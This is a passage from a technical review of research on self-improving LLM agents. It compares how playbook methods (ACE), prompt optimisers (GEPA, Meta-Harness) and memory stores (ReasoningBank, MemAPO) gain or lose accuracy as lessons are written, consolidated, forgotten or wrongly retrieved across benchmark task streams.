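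| Annotated run | Runs the task again while the agent notes which entries it uses | 3 | 5 |

Grouped attempts were the most dependable addition, since removing them never improved the full version. The effect of others depended on which additions they were combined with. Adding batching to plain ACE lowered Nano's score on BrowseComp+ by 1.7 points, but removing it from the full version lowered the score by 14.6. Removing failure replay lowered the full version's score on the same test from 51.3% to 33.3%, below the starting prompt's score. On RewardBench2, removing structured reflection raised Nano's score from 69.8% to 82.4%. The researchers don't report how much these scores varied across training runs, so some of the larger differences may be due to chance.

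Editing entries separately doesn't prevent forgetting. Vassilyev and colleagues followed 57 AppWorld tasks through training with Flash Lite. Each extended version of ACE solved every task at some point, but no single playbook solved more than 93% of them, because an edit that fixed one task could break another. The agent later recovered from 96% of these losses with batching and 76% with structured reflection, although its scores fluctuated less with structured reflection.

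Plain ACE also depended on a good starting playbook. Starting with an empty one, it scored 44.2% on AppWorld Challenge after 30 rounds, compared with 72.4% for the version with all the additions. When both started with nine well-written entries, the version with the additions scored only 0.9 points higher.

The comparison with GEPA has two main limits. First, Vassilyev and colleagues used DSPy's "light" setting, which best matched their budget, whereas Zhang and colleagues had used "heavy". GEPA does badly on small budgets, so the lighter setting may have hurt its results. Second, a single strong model wrote every edit in the main experiments. In a side experiment with three Claude models, the strongest, Opus, wasn't the best at editing the playbook. Claude Sonnet was more consistent, perhaps because it followed the diagnosis more closely. Vassilyev and colleagues also used a simplified version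 of ACE, with one round of reflection and no comparison of embeddings to find duplicates.

Weaker models can get much less from either method. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested GEPA, ACE and training-free GRPO on five tasks with three models of roughly 8 billion weights, repeating each experiment five times. ACE changed the three models' scores on AppWorld by −3.5, −0.4 and +4.4 points, and lowered one model's accuracy on competition maths by 7.3 points. The best of the three methods significantly beat simple prompts in only five of the 15 combinations of model and task. Gains tended to be smaller where the failures were more varied (correlation −0.5), which fits the idea that a reflector has trouble drawing one general lesson from many different mistakes.

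### The same procedure can write a good or a bad playbook

*Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) built each ACE playbook three times from the same training tasks in different orders. On AppWorld with Qwen3.8-27B, the agent scored 78.4% without a playbook and 82.5%, 58.9% and 30.0% with the three playbooks. In these runs, the reflector's input showed which of a task's automatic checks had failed. When the input showed only whether the whole task had passed, all three playbooks lowered the score, one of them by 69.6 points.

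Much of this harm came from a rule that told the agent always to include a non-empty answer in the call that reports completion at the end of every AppWorld task. Many tasks expect no answer. The agent gave one on 69.0% of these tasks with such rules in the prompt, compared with 37.5% without them. The reflector marked the rule helpful 123 times and never harmful, because it had attempts in which the agent followed the rule but no matching attempts without it. A playbook with only the entries that had the best counters was still harmful in three of the four settings where the first playbook had done harm.

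Pham and colleagues replaced the counters with an experiment. They group the entries by topic into eight blocks. For each practice task, they include or leave out each block at random, with equal probability. The effect of a block is then

effect = average success with the block − average success without it

Suppose the agent runs 400 practice tasks and a block appears in half of them. If the agent solves 124 of the 200 tasks with the block (62%) and 148 of the 200 without it (74%), the block's estimated effect is −12 percentage points. The other blocks appear about equally often in both groups, so their effects roughly cancel out. The method keeps the blocks with positive estimated effects. It shortens several playbooks this way, then tests the shortened and full versions and an empty playbook on new practice tasks, and uses whichever scores best.

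Average success across three models, three benchmarks and both ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet was 66.9% with the method, compared with 55.5% with whole playbooks, 54.1% with no playbook and 53.8% when the agent chose which lessons to keep. With ACE, the method never scored more than 0.8 points below an agent without a playbook. It requires a few hundred extra rollouts on tasks with reliable scores. These rollouts provide the kind of validation that GEPA performs and ACE omits, so ACE needs less computation partly because it takes the risk of using untested entries.

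### MemAPO: some lessons for every task, others on request

*Generalizable Self-Evolving Memory for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Liang, Bei and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemAPO, which divides its lessons between the prompt and a memory store. When the model answers a training question correctly, MemAPO turns the solution into a strategy and describes the questions it suits. When the model fails, it reflects and tries again, and MemAPO summarises the failure as a general warning.

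For each new question, MemAPO retrieves up to three strategies whose descriptions are similar enough to the question and adds them to the prompt along with all the warnings. After the failed booking, for example, a warning never to invent missing details would appear on every later task, while a strategy for filling in restaurant forms would appear only for similar requests.

MemAPO also tests a revised strategy before accepting it. The model has to use the revision to solve a sample of the questions that the old version handled. If the model fails any of them, MemAPO keeps the old strategy and stores the new one separately.

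Liang and colleagues tested MemAPO on six sets of reasoning, maths and exam questions, training on pairs of related sets. With GPT-4o mini, average accuracy was 48.8% without optimisation, 63.6% with TextGrad and 70.7% with MemAPO. MemAPO's optimisation cost an average of 31 cents per run, compared with 70 cents for TextGrad's. In a harder test, they trained on maths and history questions together. MemAPO scored 61.8% on maths and 72.6% on history, compared with 59.0% and 69.6% for TextGrad. The history score without optimisation was 71.9%, slightly higher than with TextGrad's single prompt.

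The next table shows GPT-4o mini's accuracy in percent on the two maths sets with each kind of lesson.

| Lessons in the prompt | AQuA-RAT | Gaokao MathQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 39.4 |
| Warnings, on every question | 77.9 | 60.2 |
| Retrieved strategies | 80.5 | 61.0 |
| Both | 82.5 | 62.2 |

The warnings alone did nearly as well as the retrieved strategies. Using both added only about three correct answers on each test set, so these results aren't strong evidence that the combination is better. Some of the gain on AQuA-RAT probably came from better general habits, since asking the model to reason step by step raised its accuracy there to 69.5%. The study tested only two small, older models on single questions rather than agent tasks, and it didn't include GEPA or ACE.

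### Which tasks read an update

Playbooks make it hard to tell prompt optimisation from memory by how a method writes its lessons. ACE adds entries one at a time, like ReasoningBank, and can learn from either a training set or a stream. It is more useful to distinguish methods by whether the model sees an update on every later task or only on some. *KACE* (2026), a method for mathematical reasoning, groups ACE with GEPA and DSPy's optimisers on this basis, since each produces one text that the model reads on every call. KACE itself stores lessons on separate cards and chooses which to show the model based on the subject area and the stage of its solving procedure.

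This choice determines how many tasks a lesson affects. The rule about non-empty answers did so much harm because the agent read it on every task. If the rule had been in a memory store, the agent might have retrieved it only for requests like the one that produced it. The warning about missing details is more useful in the prompt, where it can help with flights as well as restaurants.

A system can decide how widely to share each lesson. *RIZZ* (2026) keeps a playbook for each narrow branch of tasks, one for each family of related tasks, and one for all tasks. It requires evidence from several branches before it shares a lesson broadly, because a rule that helps with one family may harm performance on another.

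## The same experience written to memory in different ways

Pham and colleagues' three AppWorld playbooks came from the same training tasks but gave very different results. Because ACE attempts each task with its current playbook, the trajectories differed as well as the edits. To measure the effect of the writing alone, researchers can collect one set of trajectories and turn it into memory in several ways. Ten past bookings, for example, could become ten separate records, a set of lessons that a model writes after reading all ten, or a set of lessons that it revises after reading each one. Since all three memories come from the same bookings, differences in experience can't explain why an agent does better with one than with another.

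Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), a different team from ACE's designers, ran a series of experiments of this kind in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They studied consolidation, in which a model rewrites several trajectories or memory items into shorter, more general lessons. The agent usually read the whole memory on every task, so failed retrieval couldn't explain the results.

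### Nineteen puzzles the model could already solve

The main experiments use puzzles modelled on ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to new grids. The model did this by writing a short Python program. Zhang and colleagues generated each puzzle by combining one of six ways to select shapes with one of seven operations on them, such as selecting the shapes inside a frame and recolouring them. They therefore knew which puzzles belonged to the same family.

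They took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and supplied correct solutions for it to draw lessons from. When GPT-5.4 consolidated all the solutions in one pass, it still solved 18 of the puzzles by one of the paper's counts and all 19 by another. When it updated its lessons after each puzzle and went through the set ten times, it solved only 10. (The paper's abstract gives the failure rate as 54% and the main text as 46%. Nine failures out of 19 is 47%.)

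The gap shrank to about 14 points when the researchers repeated the experiment ten times. Accuracy averaged 70.0% with lessons written in one pass and 55.8% with lessons updated puzzle by puzzle. Part of the drop from 100% may be luck, because the researchers had picked puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved, and it might not have solved them all again even without memory. This doesn't affect the gap between the two ways of writing lessons.

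A larger test used 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory at least some of the time. Over ten runs, it averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass of updates and 38.5% after ten passes. After the tenth pass, it failed 13 of the puzzles in all ten runs.

### Longer streams and stronger models

Similar declines appeared on other benchmarks. On ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4-mini went through the same 485 attempts 20 times, revising its lessons as it went. Its average test score fell from 7.45 after the first round to −8.66 after the last. On ALFWorld, updating in batches gave success rates 17 to 38 points lower than consolidating everything at once.

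On WebShop, an agent using a memory built with Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) scored 0.64 after 8 examples but 0.20 after 128, the same as with no memory. Part of the drop came from a routine for turning to the next page of results until a suitable product appeared, which didn't specify what made a product suitable. In a single run on 50 shopping tasks, deleting this routine raised GPT-5.4-mini's perfect purchases from 7 to 14 and cut its page turns from 421 to 181.

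Some of these results might have occurred because weak models wrote the memories, so Zhang and colleagues also gave four strong models control of their own memory. Each ran in a general-purpose coding agent and could inspect, revise or delete entries. The table gives accuracy in percent on 50 puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best score along the way | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
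| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four peaked within the first 128 steps and then declined, although Claude Sonnet 5 still finished 8 points above its score without memory. Each peak is partly luck because it is the best of several scores, so the later falls are somewhat overstated. The same applies to a test of seven published memory systems, each of which fell from its best score in at least one setting. Some of those falls were under 3 points, but ACE fell 50 points on AppWorld with GPT-5.4-mini.

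Prompt length doesn't explain the decline, because accuracy fell by less than 4 points when the researchers padded the puzzle prompts to about 790,000 tokens. *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (2026) likewise describes agents that perform worse as they write to their own memory but hold steady when that memory is frozen. As the title indicates, similarity between entries didn't predict when a memory would fail, so the decline may not come from entries becoming too alike to tell apart.

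### How correct solutions become bad lessons

Zhang and colleagues trace the bad lessons to three causes: the model groups dissimilar episodes together, leaves out the conditions under which a lesson applies, or fits its lessons too closely to a narrow stream of examples.

The 19-puzzle stream shows how bad grouping can hurt performance. After ten passes, one run's memory of six puzzle families had shrunk to a single lesson: treat the largest shape as a frame, keep only the shapes inside it, and hollow them out. GPT-5.4 then attempted a new puzzle that only required erasing every shape of one colour. With the lesson in its context, it wrote a program that looked for a frame, and the program failed on all ten test grids. Without memory, it wrote a short program that passed on all ten. The model can tell the families apart after seeing enough puzzles. When it was free to store solutions unchanged,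 it kept examples of all six families, but only after seeing 568 puzzles. A model that has to write lessons after every batch must start writing them long before that point.

A lesson can also lose its conditions as a model rewrites it. One ScienceWorld memory suggested a lighter, fire or oven for changing the state of a substance, though some of these tasks require freezing. In a run of ExpeL on ALFWorld, the top-rated rule began as advice for tasks that involve examining one object with another. After 200 updates, it advised the agent to prioritise actions that advance the current subgoal, which applies to any task. The rule had 99 votes by then, but most were for earlier rules, because the system kept the vote count each time it replaced the text. The booking agent's lesson, "ask how many people are coming if the user hasn't said", might similarly become "ask how many people are coming",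 and the agent would start to annoy users who had already given the number.

Narrow streams cause the opposite problem. When the researchers repeatedly supplied puzzles from one family, the model still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations. An ACE playbook for ALFWorld had a similar fault. One entry was an instruction to finish heating tasks by putting the mug in the cabinet, but other heating tasks involve different objects and destinations.

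This decline differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a system loses old skills while learning new tasks. The 19 puzzles stayed the same, and GPT-5.4 had correct solutions at every update. Mixing old tasks with new ones is a common remedy for forgetting, but here batches that mixed several kinds of task produced worse memories than batches of one kind. The memories had also lost useful rules and gained some that had never been true. The two problems can still look alike, since the memory that shrank to one lesson had lost what it held about the other families.

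### Which part of an update does the damage

To separate the possible causes, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 process the same puzzles in the same order, one per update, and restricted what it could read or change in the memory. Without memory, it solved 38.6% of the test puzzles. The table gives its accuracy after 400 updates.

| How the model updates the memory | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing lessons | 43.2 |
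| Adds lessons and sees the old ones, but can't change them | 50.0 |
| Adds and deletes lessons, but can't edit them | 64.0 |
| Adds lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0 |
| Keeps the correct programs and writes no lessons | 76.6 |

The paper calls rewriting the most damaging single step, but the figures don't clearly support this. Preventing rewriting gained 6.8 points, which is no more than the usual variation between runs. Hiding the old lessons gained another 20, likely because a model that reads a faulty lesson builds the next one on it.

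Without seeing its old lessons, the model can't avoid repeating them. With eight puzzles per update, the store grew to nearly five times as many entries as when old lessons were visible, and eventually exceeded the model's context limit. Accuracy was also slightly lower. Making fewer, larger updates is more practical. When GPT-5.4 could rewrite its lessons but processed 32 puzzles at a time, it reached 59.0% accuracy.

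Part of the remaining gap may come from the format of the stored solutions, which were working code. When the researchers stored solutions described in ordinary language instead, accuracy was 70.4%, about the same as with the best set of lessons.

### Repairing a memory with GEPA

Zhang and colleagues also tried to compensate for a damaged memory by optimising the prompt around it. They ran GEPA on the agent after ten passes of updates, and accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The selected prompt tells the model to treat any strategy from memory "only as a tentative hint, not a correct rule" and to ignore it if it conflicts with the model's own reasoning about the examples.

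GEPA therefore recovered much of the loss by making the agent rely less on its memory, which still contained the faulty lessons. The researchers didn't report a score for the same prompt with the memory removed, so the lessons may have contributed nothing to the improvement.

### Separate records compared with lessons

If consolidation loses useful details, an agent might do better with the records themselves. Zhang and colleagues tested this by placing all the records in the agent's context and comparing the results with those from consolidated memory. The records weren't completely raw, because a model had summarised each attempt once, but it never merged attempts. The table gives success rates in percent, and the ALFWorld figures are averages over four repeats.

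| Test and model | No memory | All records | ACE | ACE with known answers | AWM | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 51.6 | 91.1 | 75.3 | – | 69.1 | 57.1 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5-mini | 50.5 | 81.9 | 60.4 | – | 46.4 | 48.2 |
| AppWorld, Qwen3.5-27B | 66 | 73 | 65 | 76 | 68 | 68 |
| AppWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 52 | 59 | 52 | 57 | 52 | 52 |
| AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 66 | 74 | 60 | 68 | 64 |

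The records did much better on ALFWorld. The differences were smaller on AppWorld, where ACE had the best score with two of the four models tested. It beat the best selection of records by three tasks out of 100 with Qwen3.5-27B and by four with Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku scored 14 points lower when ACE had known answers than when it didn't, which fits the variation Pham and colleagues found between playbooks.

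In another experiment, the agent could keep a solution unchanged, delete an entry or consolidate. It mostly kept solutions and generally solved more puzzles than an agent that had to consolidate every batch. Almost all of the benefit came from the stored solutions. With only its written lessons, the agent did no better than without memory.

The paper's abstract reports that agents with this choice had twice the accuracy of agents forced to consolidate, but ten repeated runs with GPT-5.4 showed no consistent advantage. After 400 steps with one puzzle per update, free choice scored 49.0% and forced consolidation 43.2%. Free choice scored lower than forced consolidation with eight puzzles per update (39.8% compared with 47.8%) and with 32 (55.4% compared with 59.0%). The evidence for keeping solutions is much stronger than the evidence that a model can choose well when to consolidate.

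### Agents copy mistakes from records

Many of these experiments stored correct solutions or successful attempts, which made the records look safer than they would be in use, because a working agent has to store its own attempts and some will be wrong. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, using three agents that mostly ran on GPT-4o mini. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network. Each agent retrieves the most similar past tasks and reads their stored outputs as examples. The table gives success rates in percent.

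| What the agent stores | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the initial examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts that a model judges good | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Attempts that match the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Xiong and colleagues found that storing every attempt was worse than adding nothing to memory. They also found that the more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, even if that output was wrong. If the agent then stores its new output, it can repeat the mistake in later tasks.

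To measure the effect, they let the driving agent retrieve the same past tasks but replaced its stored outputs with correct ones. Performance improved at once. The gap between the two versions then widened over time if the agent had stored every attempt or trusted a model's judgement, but gradually closed if it had stored only attempts close to the known answer.

*Memory Contagion* (2026) reports that biased experiences affected later behaviour even when consolidation was perfect, and that the effect was detectable when only 20% of the memories were biased.

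A correct record can also mislead an agent if the new task is too different from the recorded one. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) describes a coding agent that copied commands from a trajectory in another domain and got errors when it ran them. A general written insight, which advised the agent to inspect the evaluation code before improving a model, led to a successful solution. This is a single case, but it illustrates why designers want memory to include general lessons.

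### Writing a lesson for one task and discarding it

An agent can store only records and write lessons from them when it needs them. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested this in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. For each task, their agent retrieves similar trajectories and either reads them directly or has a model turn them into guidance, such as a plan based on successes or a warning based on failures. It chooses an option based on how well each has worked on similar tasks. The agent discards the guidance afterwards, so a mistake in it can't directly affect the next task.

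Across three benchmarks and three models, this agent averaged 59.9% on separate test tasks. Agents that stored trajectories averaged 53.5%, those that stored lessons 49.0%, and those that stored both 49.3%. In a closer comparison, the agent wrote guidance the same way but either discarded it or kept it for later. Discarding it scored 3.3 to 28.0 points higher across the four settings.

Each version of the agent collected its own trajectories, and an agent with better guidance would also have had better attempts to learn from. These results therefore don't isolate the effect of the writing as cleanly as the puzzle experiments do. Discarding the guidance also doesn't remove every error. If the agent follows bad advice, its trajectory will contain the resulting mistake, and a model may later turn that trajectory into the same bad advice.

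Wang and colleagues also tested how much the content of a lesson matters. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of lessons for AppWorld, each pair giving a correct and an incorrect rule for the same situation. An agent solved 23% of 30 tasks without lessons, 40% with the correct lessons and 20% with the incorrect ones. A good lesson can therefore help a great deal, but the difficulty is getting a model to write one reliably from experience.

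### Keeping the store small

Records accumulate as long as the agent is in use, and eventually they won't fit in its context. Retrieval reduces how many the agent reads at once, but the store keeps growing. Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will need some form of abstraction in the long run, to save space and to combine what they have learned from different tasks.

Deleting records can postpone the problem without rewriting anything. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini did nearly as well with 64 selected records (89.0%) as with the full set (91.1%). Xiong and colleagues tested a rule that deletes records the agent seldom retrieves or that have repeatedly led to poor results. It cut the hospital agent's store from 1,012 records to 248 and raised its accuracy from 38.9% to 42.9%. But the rule relied on known answers to identify poor results. When a model judged the results instead, deleting records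 on that basis lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%.

Consolidation can work well. *Use and Disuse* (2026) follows a lesson about using a desk lamp through repeated updates on ALFWorld. After tasks with different objects supported the lesson, it became more general, and details of individual tasks disappeared from the memory. In the same run, the agent revised its explanation of earlier failed searches after later ones succeeded. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often consolidation works well.

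An agent can fail even with a well-written memory if it follows the wrong part of it. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) diagnoses failures by comparing a failed run that used memory with a run on the same task without it. One of its failure categories covers cases where the agent followed a sound item although the memory held another that suited the task better.

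## Streams whose tasks change: interference, forgetting and wrong retrieval

An agent may book a restaurant table, query a database and fix a program in the same afternoon. A lesson from one task can harm the agent's work on another, either because the agent reads the lesson where it doesn't apply or because the lesson replaces one the agent still needs.

### Six benchmarks, apart and together

*AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested five learning methods on 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks. The benchmarks were AppWorld, BFCL, SWE-bench Verified, Humanity's Last Exam, BrowseComp-Plus (research questions that the agent answers by searching a fixed set of documents) and Tau2 (telecom support, with a model playing the customer). Some agents had a separate memory for each benchmark. Others carried one memory through the six benchmarks in sequence, or through all 300 tasks in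 shuffled order. The agents never saw the correct answers, so they had to learn from their own judgement and from signals such as error messages.

Learning raised accuracy only slightly compared with an agent that learned nothing, by an average of 1.4 points with separate memories, 0.8 in sequence and 0.9 when shuffled. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 2.4 points on average and Claude Opus 4.7 gained 1.2, but GPT-5.4 lost 0.6. Yan and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 was too weak to produce enough successes to learn from. However, its low average accuracy was mostly due to Humanity's Last Exam, where it scored 2%. Without any learning, it beat Gemini on AppWorld, BFCL and BrowseComp-Plus.

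The table shows the average gain in points for each method. AutoSkill stores reusable skills, and Harness is the researchers' own combination of an evolving prompt, skills and memory.

| Method | What the agent reads | Separate | In sequence | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | The whole playbook | +2.28 | +2.26 | −1.26 |
| Harness | Lessons built into the prompt | +1.91 | −0.86 | +1.01 |
| A-Mem | Retrieved notes | +1.93 | +1.71 | +2.22 |
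| ReasoningBank | Retrieved lessons | +0.78 | +0.46 | +1.79 |
| AutoSkill | Retrieved skills | −0.07 | +0.19 | +0.72 |

ACE had its worst results on the shuffled stream, where all three retrieval methods had their best. A likely reason is that an ACE agent reads the lessons from all six benchmarks on every task. With Claude, the playbook had 1,251 entries by the end of the stream. About five sixths of ACE's drop came from BFCL and Tau2, the two benchmarks in which the agent calls tools on behalf of a user.

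These differences are small for tests of this size. With 50 tasks per benchmark, each task is worth two percentage points, and the order of the tasks could change the result a lot. GPT-5.4 with A-Mem solved 12%, 54% and 84% of the same Tau2 tasks in three orders. The baseline is also uncertain, because Yan and colleagues used the same baseline scores for all three orders. About nine tenths of Claude's average gain came from Tau2, where the baseline agent scored 80% and the learning agents averaged 87%. If the baseline agent failed a few of those tasks by chance, most of Claude's gain would disappear.

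The contrast between ACE and ReasoningBank is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the baseline. ACE did better with separate memories in seven of the nine combinations of model and task order, and ReasoningBank did better on the shuffled stream in seven. But the experiment scored each task only when it came up, so it can't show whether an agent forgot how to do earlier tasks.

### Easy tasks first

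The order of tasks can matter even within one benchmark. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran ReasoningBank and AWM on WebArena with GPT-5-mini, three times per setting. In the benchmark's usual order, ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 54.8% to 56.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank averaged 4.5 points below the agent without memory.

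Tasks are usually ordered roughly from easy to hard, which gives the agent early successes to learn from. AgentStream shuffled the tasks within each benchmark in every arrangement, so its agents lacked this help. That may be one reason its gains were small.

Memory also made results less repeatable. On WebArena's 180 GitLab tasks, the best and worst of three runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. An early mistake can affect many later tasks. In one case, a map website failed to load a route, and the agent estimated the distance with a formula for the shortest path between two points on a sphere. This sometimes gave an acceptable answer, so the agent stored this method and used it on later map tasks. The earlier a run happened to store it, the more often the agent retrieved it.

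Ye and colleagues gave the model that writes the lessons the grading criteria, error messages from the web pages and a warning against strategies that a browser can't carry out. This raised ReasoningBank's score slightly, from 49.8% to 52.7% in one shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the other. Both scores were still below that of the agent without memory.

### Streams that change in blocks

Chen and colleagues measured forgetting directly by running ReasoningBank, GEPA and Meta-Harness on four streams. Each stream is divided into blocks of 50 tasks of the same kind. Some tasks are database questions from the BIRD benchmark, which the agent answers by writing a query. Others are BFCL requests, which are either incomplete, so the agent has to ask for a missing detail, or complete, so it loses points for asking.

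| Stream | Blocks, in order |
|---|---|
| Topic | Database questions about Formula 1, a programmers' community, and thrombosis |
| Workflow | Incomplete requests, complete requests |
| Domain | ScienceWorld, complete requests, Formula 1 questions |
| Compound | Programmers' community questions, Formula 1 questions, incomplete requests, complete requests |

All agents used Gemini 3.6 Flash and learned after each task whether they had succeeded. They were not told what kind of task they were getting or when one block ended and another began.

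Meta-Harness can change more of the agent than the other two methods. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, designed it to improve the code around a model as well as the prompt. It repeats four steps:

1. A coding agent searches a folder that holds the code, scores and full trajectories of every earlier harness.
2. The coding agent writes one or more new harnesses.
3. A program checks that each new harness works and scores it on a set of tasks.
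4. The program adds the new code, scores and trajectories to the folder.

GEPA's reflection model reads a few trajectories at a time, whereas the coding agent in Meta-Harness can look through all of them. In the most demanding experiment, the agent read a median of 82 files per round. Access to the trajectories seems to improve results. On a set of text classification tasks, median accuracy was 50.0% when the agent could read them, and about 35% when it had only scores or scores with summaries. The selected harness scored 48.6% on the test sets, compared with 40.9% for ACE, and added less than a quarter as much text to the context. However, Lee and colleagues searched for a harness that suits a fixed distribution of tasks, so these results don't show how well it copes when the tasks change.

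In Chen and colleagues' version, the coding agent edits the prompt, memory files, skill files and control code of an agent working through a stream of tasks. Meta-Harness accepts an edit only if the edit improves accuracy on validation tasks from the current block.

### Plasticity and stability

At the end of each block, Chen and colleagues tested the agent on every kind of task in the stream. Let A(t, k) be its accuracy on kind k after t tasks, and B(k) its accuracy on that kind before any learning. Four measures follow:

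- Plasticity is the gain on a kind of task by the end of its own block: P(k) = A(end of block k, k) − B(k).
- Interference is the average loss on a kind of task before its block begins: I(k) = average of max(0, B(k) − A(t, k)).
- Forgetting is the part of the score that later blocks take away: F(k) = max(0, A(end of block k, k) − A(end of stream, k)).
- Stability is the two losses together with a minus sign: S(k) = −(I(k) + F(k)). The best possible value is 0.

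The researchers averaged these over the kinds of task in each stream and then over the four streams. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Method | Plasticity | Stability | Gain at the end of the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.5 |
| GEPA | +6.2 | −4.3 | +3.7 |
| Meta-Harness | +2.2 | −2.1 | +1.4 |

GEPA learned the most and also lost the most, but it still finished ahead. Chen and colleagues call this a trade-off between plasticity and stability. The averages for Meta-Harness don't fit that description well, because it was slightly worse than ReasoningBank on both plasticity and stability. No method helped much on the topic stream, where the final results ranged from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 0.3.

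Part of the trade-off comes from how the measures work. The score at the end of a block counts towards both plasticity and forgetting, so if it is two points too high by luck, the method looks more plastic and, provided the score later falls, more forgetful. An agent that learns nothing also can't forget anything it learned. Because stability counts losses but not gains, random variation alone will make it negative.

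### Learning to ask, then learning not to

The workflow stream is the clearest case of forgetting. Before any learning, the agent asked for the missing detail in about 5% of incomplete requests. After GEPA had worked through 50 such requests, the agent asked in 29.8% of the test cases, and its accuracy was 15.5 points higher.

The next 50 requests contained every detail, and GEPA rewrote its instructions to make the agent call tools without asking questions first. On incomplete requests, the agent now asked in only 11.2% of cases, and GEPA's gain fell from 15.5 points to 2.5, a forgetting of 13.0 points. On complete requests, GEPA gained 6.5 points and had no interference. Over the whole stream, plasticity was therefore (15.5 + 6.5) / 2 = 11.0 and stability was −(13.0 + 0) / 2 = −6.5.

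An agent that asks only when a required detail is missing would do well on both kinds of request. But during the second block, GEPA's scores came only from complete requests. On those, a prompt that never asks does as well as one that asks when necessary, so GEPA could drop the rule about asking without lowering its scores.

Meta-Harness did much the same on the compound stream. After the incomplete requests, it wrote a rule against guessing in its prompt, memory and skill files, and the agent asked for clarification in 60.8% of the test cases. During the next block, one accepted edit replaced the text in all three places. The agent then asked in only 8.5% of cases and lost most of its 13.8-point gain.

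On the workflow stream, ReasoningBank's gain on incomplete requests fell from 12.5 points to 4.5. ReasoningBank deletes nothing, so the lessons about asking were still in the store, but the agent often retrieved other items. On 52% of incomplete test requests, the nearest item came from a complete request, and on 46% of complete requests it came from an incomplete one. Chen and colleagues call this "retrieval collision".

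Incomplete and complete requests involve the same tools and use nearly the same words. The average cosine similarity between an incomplete request and its nearest stored neighbour was 0.837 among incomplete requests and 0.840 among complete ones. No similarity threshold could separate the two kinds, and the system did about as well as it would have by choosing between the two blocks at random.

The 52% figure probably also depends on how many items of each kind are in the store, which here held 50 of each. If complete requests outnumbered incomplete ones by nine to one, the wrong lessons would presumably be retrieved more often, although nobody has tested this.

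### How a shared prompt loses old rules

GEPA can lose useful rules even when the new tasks don't contradict them, because it rewrites the same section of the prompt in every block. On the topic stream, rules about the Formula 1 database made up all of this section after the first block, 75% after the second and 40% after the third. Over the same period, the agent's gain on Formula 1 questions fell from 7.5 points to 3.5, and then became a loss of 2.0 points.

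On the compound stream, GEPA had written seven sections about databases, totalling 3,386 characters. When the stream moved on to incomplete requests, GEPA condensed the database sections into one of 1,034 characters. The agent had gained 4.0 points on Formula 1 questions but lost this gain by the end.

GEPA can remove rules from a prompt without the agent losing much accuracy. On the same stream, the rules from the programmers' community block shrank from the whole prompt to 15% of it, but the agent kept 6.0 of the 7.0 points it had gained on those questions. Some of the removed rules may have been useless, or the general rules that replaced them may have worked as well.

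On the domain stream, GEPA kept all six of its ScienceWorld sections word for word and added new ones for the later tasks. The text grew from 4,372 characters to 7,621, and there was no forgetting. But GEPA doesn't reliably preserve old sections. When the compound stream moved from databases to tool calls, which was also a large change, GEPA compressed the old rules.

Repeated rewriting may cause some of the loss, since GPT-5.4's written lessons got worse even when the puzzles stayed the same. Chen and colleagues' experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of changing tasks.

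### Harm before a new kind of task arrives

Both families can also make an agent worse at tasks it hasn't seen. GEPA can do this because it uses the same prompt for every task. After two blocks of database questions on the compound stream, the prompt included instructions to inspect the available data and to test queries before answering. When Chen and colleagues then tested the agent on incomplete BFCL requests, its accuracy was 6.8 points lower than before any learning. The instructions had encouraged it to look things up with its tools when it should have asked the user.

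ReasoningBank did harm in a different way, by retrieving irrelevant lessons. It has no minimum similarity for retrieval, so until its store holds items from a new kind of task, it retrieves items from other kinds. The agent therefore read a lesson about database queries on every incomplete request. The resulting loss was up to 3.2 points, smaller than the loss from GEPA's prompt. On the topic stream, lessons about the first two databases lowered accuracy on the thrombosis questions by 3.5 points.

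Requiring a minimum similarity for retrieval might prevent much of this. The average cosine similarity with the nearest item of the same kind was at least 0.77 for all six kinds of task. Between different kinds, apart from the two sets of BFCL requests, it was never above 0.65. A cutoff of about 0.7 would therefore exclude most of the irrelevant lessons, but also any useful ones from related topics. Chen and colleagues discuss a cutoff but report no test of one. They note that questions about two different databases were barely more similar than questions from different domains, so a cutoff could not separate related topics from unrelated ones.

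### Mixing the tasks

If forgetting occurs because old tasks stop arriving, mixing the tasks should help. Chen and colleagues tried this with the four kinds of task from the compound stream. The table shows the average gain in points after 200 tasks.

| Method | In blocks | Mixed |
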